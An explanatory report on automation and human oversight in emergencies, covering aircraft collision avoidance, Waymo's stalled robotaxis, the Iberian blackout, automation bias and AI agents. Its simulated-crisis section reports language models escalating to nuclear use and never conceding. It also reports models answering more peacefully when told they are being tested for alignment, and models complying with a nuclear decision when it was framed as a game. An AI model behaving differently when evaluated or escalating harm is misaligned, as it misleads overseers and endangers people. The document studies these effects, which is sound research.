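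Speed is not always a good reason to automate a decision, however. In *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty*, Wählisch warns that once agencies expect computers to anticipate events, "deliberation risks becoming delay". This is an opinion piece without data, but the concern is valid because some emergencies leave time to deliberate. If a river will not reach the low streets for six hours, a council loses very little by discussing the evacuation for half an hour.

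### A fighter jet that pulls itself out of a dive

A fighter pilot can faint in a hard turn because the force drains blood from the brain. Pilots can also become disoriented, or concentrate on a target and not notice the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control of the plane in these cases.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. Only when the path is about to touch a safety margin above the terrain does the system take control, level the wings, pull up at about five times the force of gravity and return control to the pilot. It acts later than an alert pilot would, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

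In 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived towards the desert while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Counting these saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have crashed.

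The system has a very narrow task, which is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and a single manoeuvre achieves this in nearly every case. It does not avoid other aircraft, and it uses programmed rules rather than a model that learned from data. The correct response also doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. It is the same whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or been distracted, and it would be the same for a cause that nobody had thought of, as long as the controls still work and the map is correct. Whether the floodgate should close, by contrast, depends on why the water is rising or falling.

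### Errors of omission and commission

A machine that decides alone can make an error of omission, by doing nothing when it should act, or an error of commission, by acting when it shouldn't. Auto GCAS would make an error of omission if it let an aircraft hit a hill, and an error of commission if it pulled up in the middle of a safe manoeuvre. Sharma and Pursiainen add that either error can start in the inputs, the processing or the output. In the town, the gauge might be wrong, the rule might not fit the situation, or the gate's motor might jam.

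Designers usually trade the risk of acting unnecessarily against the risk of acting too late. For example, a floodgate set to close when the water reaches 3.5 metres will sometimes close unnecessarily, while one set to close at 4.5 metres will sometimes close too late. A level that balanced the two errors in past floods may be badly wrong for a different kind of flood.

One wrong action does more damage when other machines react to it. Suppose a power grid loses 100 megawatts (MW) of generation, the disturbance makes other generators disconnect, and each round of disconnections is g times as large as the one before. The total loss in megawatts is:

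100 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 100 / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.5, the grid loses 200 MW in total and stabilizes. If g is 0.9, it loses 1,000 MW. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the disconnections continue until nothing is left to disconnect or something else stops them. The owner of a single generator cannot determine g because it depends on how everyone else's equipment responds.

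Failures also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs through which a local fault can reach many other services. A power cut can even stop vehicles that run on their own batteries.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

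Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the cars were programmed to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car also asked remote staff to confirm its choice before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

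That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers, and in some cases the delays worsened traffic jams that the dark signals had already caused. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to move certain cars before others, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

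As the power cut continued, city officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

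Simple arithmetic shows why small power cuts had not revealed the problem. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 8 cars will need help at once, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than 1 in 10,000, so staff who can handle 20 cars at once seem sufficient. But if a power cut makes a fifth of the cars need help at once, the staff will have 160 to handle. The first calculation doesn't account for this because it assumes that the cars' problems are unrelated.

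The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but not this many, so a check on whether each junction looked familiar might have found nothing wrong. Waymo's account does not show the cars behaving erratically. They stopped and requested human input, as many people would want a machine to do when a situation is uncertain. The delay came from the part of the system that depended on people, and Waymo responded by allowing the cars to do more without human input.

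This remedy reduces some errors of omission but risks errors of commission. A car that no longer asks staff for help will not wait in a queue, but it will sometimes cross a junction where a person would have told it to stay put. Waymo doesn't say how often staff had rejected a car's choice, which one would need to know to judge this trade-off. It also doesn't say how many cars stalled, how long they waited or whether they delayed an ambulance. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut, which is plausible, but the company has an obvious interest in that explanation.

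### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to carry out the official investigation, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents their conclusions. The machines that disconnected generators during the collapse were conventional automation, not AI, and followed fixed rules, such as disconnecting when the voltage passed a set level. The case still shows what can happen when many automatic devices act on their own in conditions that the people who set them up had not foreseen.

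Operators have to keep voltage, roughly the electrical pressure in the lines, within a narrow range. They do this partly by controlling reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines raise the voltage.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report in the trade press, fills in some of the sequence.

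| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | The grid oscillated twice. Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbed. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 MW |
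| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

The first and last large disconnections were 27 seconds apart. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators reached their limits. In the terms used above, g stayed at or above 1 long enough to bring down the grid.

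Many of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was always the same fraction of the power they produced. When such a plant cuts its output by half, it also halves the reactive power it absorbs, even if the voltage is already too high and the grid needs it to absorb more.

The safety margins were also thin. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where the usual European limit is 420, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be about to lose generators while still within its permitted range. Some generators disconnected at voltages below the required level, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a short voltage spike pass.

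Disconnecting a generator at a high voltage protects the owner's expensive equipment, but it was an error of commission for the grid whenever the generator could safely have stayed on. Plants that absorbed less reactive power as the voltage rose made something closer to an error of omission.

An automatic defence plan then cut off customers, as designed. Its designers had prepared it mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting demand helps in that case, but it does not fix excessive voltage and may even raise the voltage by lightening the load on the lines. Power Magazine reports that the plans in both countries met requirements but could not stop the collapse. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Fixed rules can therefore fail in new conditions, much as learned models can (see the section on why AI systems struggle when a situation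 is new).

Spain's operators could not prevent the cascade either. They controlled shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends automatic control of the reactors.

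The investigation recommends automation that responds to voltage, more consistent protection settings, and wider margins between normal operation and disconnection, so it does not support a general preference for human control. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* adds that the technology for these solutions already exists.

### Language models in simulated international crises

An international crisis is much harder to reduce to a threshold. Researchers can't put a language model in charge of a real crisis, but they can have it play a government in a simulation and record its decisions.

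Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had five ready-made language models act as the governments of simulated countries and scored how far the models' actions escalated over time. All five models escalated in some form, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and AI companies have since replaced those models several times. Its main legacy is its method, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted to study whether models' military choices carry legal and moral risks.

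Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

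The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields rather than cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices.

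A random-accident rule sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate miscommunication or technical failure. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. One of those two choices was already an extended nuclear campaign, which GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited".

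In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines might have called it too peaceful. However, Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, which may explain part of the change.

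The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation too. Territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count towards winning or losing. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that played well under these rules would escalate more than is desirable in a real government.

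Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have escalated less. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and to national-security experts. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students at US universities. The four exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. For each country or organisation, the players chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The researchers rated the severity of every action on a six-step scale from low to extreme.

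The models made the same choice as the students in 25–54% of cases in the first round, depending on the model, and in 16–33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17–33% of the time, and second-round agreement was hardly better than chance. The wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, which may explain part of the drop.

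Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but so did the students, which suggests that the situation itself warranted some of the increase. The students were also not experienced leaders, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

### Is a simulated war a real decision?

One objection to these experiments is that a model that launches missiles in a game may simply be playing the game. People also do things in war games that they would never do in office. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) partly supports this objection. Several of its nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was framed as a move in an academic game.

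In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much one sentence can change a model's answer. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high values for five features: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times with an added sentence that told it it was being "tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

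Average willingness fell from about 21 points to 7 with the added sentence, and it fell for all 20 models. The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models. This was mostly because success and domestic support had less effect, rather than because civilian victims had more effect for every model.

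This finding makes both peaceful and aggressive test results harder to trust. A model may look more peaceful than it would be in use if it treats the scenario as a safety test, and more aggressive if it treats it as a game. Chupilkin warns that even the low scores are not evidence that the models are safe for military use, because the scenarios gave almost no context and required a single number. A real adviser could ask for more information or refuse to choose.

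*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the researchers' wording primed them for coercion, while wording about norms strongly reduced escalation. This sensitivity would be a problem for governments even if every game were unrealistic, because officials who describe a real crisis to a model also have to choose their words, and they may not notice that their wording has changed the advice.

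The simulations show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of its restraint in another, but they do not show how often a model would start a war if a government gave it control. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to play a growing role in assessing escalation and selecting targets.

### How the cases compare

The table compares the conditions in which the machines acted in each case.

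| Case | How fast the harm came | Was the goal fixed? | Was there a safe state to stop in? | Did many units fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Seconds | Yes, to miss the ground | Yes, wings level and climbing, with control back to the pilot | No, each rescue involves one aircraft |
| Waymo | Minutes to hours | Mostly, for a single trip | For a car at the kerb, but not for many cars at a junction | Yes |
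| Iberian grid | 27 seconds between the first and last large disconnections | Yes, for each device | For each generator, but not for the grid | Yes |
| Simulated crises | Over several turns | No, since winning, avoiding war and protecting civilians conflict | The models could concede but never did | Different models often escalated in the same setting |

People had only seconds to react in both the aircraft and the grid cases. Automation saved the pilots but helped bring down the grid, so the time available does not distinguish the success from the failures.

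A fixed goal helps only if it is right for the whole system. Avoiding the ground is the right goal for both a diving aircraft and its pilot. A generator's protection system also had a clear goal, but achieving it made things worse for every other generator. If the river town had five floodgates, each protecting its own street, every gate might work perfectly and still push water into the next street.

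Designers often rely on a safe state that a machine can return to when something goes wrong. A single car that stops or a single generator that disconnects usually does little harm. But when hundreds of cars stop at junctions or thousands of megawatts of generation disconnect, the same response becomes dangerous. Testing units one at a time would not reveal this, so a company that runs a fleet also has to test what happens when most of it stops at once.

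The argument for speed is weakest in international crises, at least while leaders still have time to talk. Payne notes that President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons under deadlines that existed only because Payne had written them into the scenarios.

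## Does human oversight improve decisions made under pressure?

Giving people time to check a machine's choice helps only if the check makes a wrong decision less likely. It can also do the opposite, because people sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Suppose a machine is wrong with probability p. A reviewer catches a share d of its errors and wrongly overrules a share f of its correct choices. The chance of a wrong decision after the check is then:

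q = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct choices would raise the chance of a wrong decision to about 2.2%. If the machine is wrong 40% of the time, as the floodgate's rule might be on the night of the levee failure, the same reviewer would lower that chance to about 9%. But under stress the reviewer may catch only 30% of errors and overrule 20% of correct choices, leaving the chance of a wrong decision at 40%, the same as without review.

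The case for oversight is that people catch the errors that matter most in a crisis. They can notice that the problem has changed. An officer who hears that cellars are flooding while the river falls may stop asking when to close the gate and ask where the water is going. People also know things that nobody entered into a database, such as which caller used to maintain the levee. And a person can answer to the families and to an inquiry for the result, which gives the officer a reason to take care, though it doesn't make the decision right.

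But stress narrows people's attention, so they may miss signs that the problem has changed. They also tend to defer to machines, and they lose skills they seldom use.

### Petrov and Überlingen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computer showed one launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. He later explained that he distrusted the new system, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A program that detects the glare of rocket engines has no information about whether an attack of that size makes sense.

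Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning anyway, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. He said he was far from certain that the warning was false.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a flight crew followed a human controller instead of a correct automated instruction. Their Russian Tupolev, carrying more than 40 schoolchildren, was on a collision course with a DHL cargo Boeing near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges data between aircraft and gives the two crews coordinated instructions, in this case for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At about the same time, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They did so, according to the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died in the collision. One man in the Tupolev's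 cockpit had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another had answered that the controller was guiding them down. About 50 seconds passed between the first traffic warning and the collision.

The BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation agency, blamed both the lone controller on duty and the Tupolev's pilots in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), as Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* recounts. It also found that international rules on how pilots should respond to a collision-avoidance system were ambiguous. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

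The Petrov and Überlingen cases don't settle whether people should be able to overrule machines. Overruling the machine turned out well in the first case and badly in the second, and both are famous because of those outcomes. A crew that obeys TCAS and passes safely below the other aircraft rarely makes the news. Petrov's reasoning would also have been wrong if the United States had fired five missiles at Soviet command posts ahead of a larger attack.

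The two choices also differed. Petrov had a few minutes to judge one machine. The Tupolev's pilots had to choose between TCAS and an air traffic controller who could not see what TCAS had told them. TCAS also coordinates its instructions to the two crews, so if one crew disobeys, it makes it dangerous for the other to obey.

Other cases don't settle the question either. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. There are such stories on both sides. Learning whether oversight helps in general requires counting how often people follow or reject a machine's output when it is right and when it is wrong.

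### Why overseers defer and lose their skills

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, such as closing a floodgate because a faulty program recommends it, and errors of omission, such as ignoring water in a street because no alarm has sounded.

Besides laziness, people can have a sensible reason to check a program less. If it has been right on the last 300 nights, checking it again takes time from other work and almost never turns up anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to shift attention from a reliable system to other tasks. After a long time without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more of these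 errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but people may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft, explains why people become less able to step in. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which are often rare and difficult. The operator then gets little practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

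An operator also needs to know what has been happening. In manually run plants, operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine immediately has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

People also cannot simply watch the machine more closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a levee leaks slowly and a pump speeds up to match, the street stays dry until the pump reaches its limit.

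She saw a deeper problem in asking a person to check a computer that an organisation installed because it made better decisions than people. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, and faster, the person cannot confirm each decision in time. This objection is strongest where designers can specify the whole decision in advance, and weaker on the levee night, when the officer may have relevant information that the computer lacks.

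She mostly recommended practice. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general problem-solving. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a problem. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to act.

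Training can also fall short. Bainbridge described solutions that make the original problem worse, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to training, procedures and design in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. For example, a town that adds a page to its flood manual after every incident may end up with an officer leafing through it while the water rises.

### Are people and AI better together?

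Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

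g ≈ (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination did 2.3 points worse than the baseline.

| Experiments | Baseline | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | People alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
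| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | The better of people or AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | The better of people or AI | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

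The second row compares the combination of officer and model with whichever of the two turned out to be better. Nobody could apply that standard during a crisis, because the officer cannot know in advance which it will be. The averages also give mistakes within an experiment roughly equal weight, whereas a town might accept twenty needless evacuations of one street to avoid missing one breach.

The third row is weaker evidence for oversight in novel conditions than it first appears. A model may well do worse than people in such conditions, but in these experiments one side was better at the task as a whole. In a crisis, a model that has been better than people for years may suddenly become worse, after they have learned to trust it. The averages don't show how quickly people would notice the change.

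The experiments are also several years old, and AI models have improved since. If people's habits have not changed, more tasks will now fall in the fourth row. Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone but still beat people alone by a wide margin (g = 0.74). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

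### Cadets and drone overseers with seconds to decide

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are less prone to automation bias than other young people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger, had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

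The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

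Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures need caution because a trial counted as a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person kept their answer. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to count people as rejecting advice even when the advice confirmed their correct first answer.

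The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but it may not come from military training. The cadets took part three years later than the public, knew more about AI and were better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. The statistical model controls for practice scores and AI background, but not for every other difference between people who choose West Point and the public.

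In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI narrows the choices. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine videos it never removed the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure.

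Participants with a single available action made better and faster decisions than those with two, four or six. Cutting the choices from six to four or two made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. This is odd because, if only one action was right, going from six choices to two would raise the success rate of random guessing from 17% to 50%.

After the crash, participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than those with two or more. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. This group performed best, but its members had little to do except press the one button the AI had left them. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, which is understandable because rejecting them all would not have saved the drone.

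The improvement came from an AI filter that never removed the correct action. If it had, as it might in conditions it had no data on, the participants with one choice could not have corrected the error. Faas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers should leave people a meaningful choice, but in their experiment such a choice did not measurably improve safety.

Neither study shows how much the time limit itself mattered, because everyone in the drone study had seven seconds and the harder rounds of the aircraft task also hid more of the aircraft. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 experiment in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised about as many cardiac arrests with alerts as without. Advice that arrives under pressure may therefore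 improve performance, make no difference or make it worse, and a town would have to test its own system with its own staff to find out.

### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

Even an excellent reviewer can check only a limited number of cases per hour. Suppose software in the river town proposes where to send boats and crews, and a person has to approve each request. Three reviewers who each take two minutes per request can clear 90 an hour. On a normal flood night, 40 requests arrive per hour, so the town seems to have more than twice the reviewers it needs.

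When the levee fails, demand jumps to 300 an hour. If a requests arrive per hour and the reviewers clear c, the queue after t hours is:

waiting requests = (a − c) × t

If 300 requests arrive each hour and only 90 are handled, 105 are waiting after half an hour. The newest request then has a wait of about 70 minutes (105/90 hours). After an hour, the queue is 210 and the wait is 140 minutes. Waymo's robotaxis ran into a similar backlog during the power cut in San Francisco.

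The town would need ten reviewers to keep up. If seven more join the original three after half an hour, the queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, so every new request still waits 21 minutes. If demand instead falls back to 40 requests an hour at that point, the original three reviewers need about two more hours to catch up.

The three reviewers could also clear 300 requests an hour by spending 36 seconds on each instead of two minutes. The queue would disappear, but the reviewers would probably miss many more errors, and the town's records would still show that a person had approved every boat.

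Another option is to review urgent requests first. If 60 of the 300 are urgent, the reviewers can deal with those almost at once and still have time for 30 others. But a person or software has to sort the requests, and software trained on ordinary floods may rank the most unusual one last.

Finally, the town could let the software act if nobody answers within ten minutes. This keeps boats moving, but it means a person only monitors the software's decisions instead of approving them, on the night when the software is least reliable. The council should at least make that choice beforehand, rather than learn afterwards that the software was set up this way.

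### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces risk, and propose four conditions for it. The overseer must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in a fit state to act (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

| Condition | How the levee night undermines it | What might help |
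|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The link to the floodgate fails, or approval comes after the boat has left | A manual control at the gate and somebody nearby to use it |
| Adequate information | Some gauges are silent, and the officer has just arrived | A display of missing data and a second source, such as a crew on the levee |
| Fitness to act | The officer has been awake for twenty hours | Shifts, breaks and a deputy who can take over |
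| Suitable motives | The officer has told local radio that the crest has passed | A colleague without that commitment reviews the decision |

Sterz and colleagues warn about options that people formally have but can't use in practice, as well as more obvious failures such as a button that doesn't work. For example, an officer who may reject a plan has very little power over the outcome if they have no other plan, no boats and only four seconds to answer.

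Some safeguards can backfire. If an officer has to write a report after overruling the software but not after approving its choice, approval becomes the easier option. The officer may approve a doubtful plan because the doubts would be hard to justify in writing. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove that difference, though it would also lengthen the queue of plans awaiting review.

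Information is probably the hardest condition to meet. The overseer has to recognise the danger and know an action that reduces it, though they don't need perfect knowledge. In a novel crisis, perhaps nobody knows such an action. Also, if "enough" information means enough to reduce the risk, people can confirm that the overseer had it only after the outcome is known. The four conditions are more useful for predicting why oversight would fail than for showing that it will succeed.

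How much an overseer needs also depends on the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of oversight, in order of difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. It also distinguishes oversight in the moment from oversight of the system over days or weeks. An engineer who compares a month of floodgate decisions with the water levels is under no time pressure and may find a fault that the duty officer could not have seen. This comes too late to change the original decisions, but it could prevent the same mistake next time.

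Wilson and colleagues accuse writers and companies of "humanwashing", which means mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what that person does. Their paper is an argument about language and reports no experiment, but they rightly recommend asking what evidence there is that the person has any effect. Counting how often reviewers overrule the system only partly answers this question, because a low number could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking its output.

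### Do AI agents push people out of the loop?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using these agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

Suppose the town's agent plans an evacuation, books the buses, texts the drivers and changes the routes as roads close. It produces plans, messages and explanations faster than the officer can read them and keeps sending requests for permission to continue. By the thirtieth request, the officer may approve without reading. The officer also has to get people out quickly and check the agent, and each job makes the other harder. Over several years, staff who no longer plan evacuations themselves may lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad plan.

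Mitchell and colleagues add that these effects could reinforce each other. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Each version would then be harder to review than the last.

This is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The problem of volume needs little evidence beyond simple arithmetic about the queue. The claim that people lose their skills draws on older research into automation and newer work on programmers, essay writers and others who use AI, but not on studies of crisis teams. The training loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent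 asks a person to authorise actions that may already be part of a longer plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to agents too.

Training may help people oversee AI better. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at finding them later. The West Point results also suggest that automation bias varies between groups and isn't a fixed human trait. Mitchell and colleagues recommend practicing regularly without AI and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Even five planted errors can be informative, because a reviewer who catches only half of such errors has about a 3% chance of catching all five. The town should use planted errors in drills, since in a real flood one could send a boat to the wrong street.

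A different interface may also help. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops collected opinions and design ideas, so they don't show which approach found the most errors.

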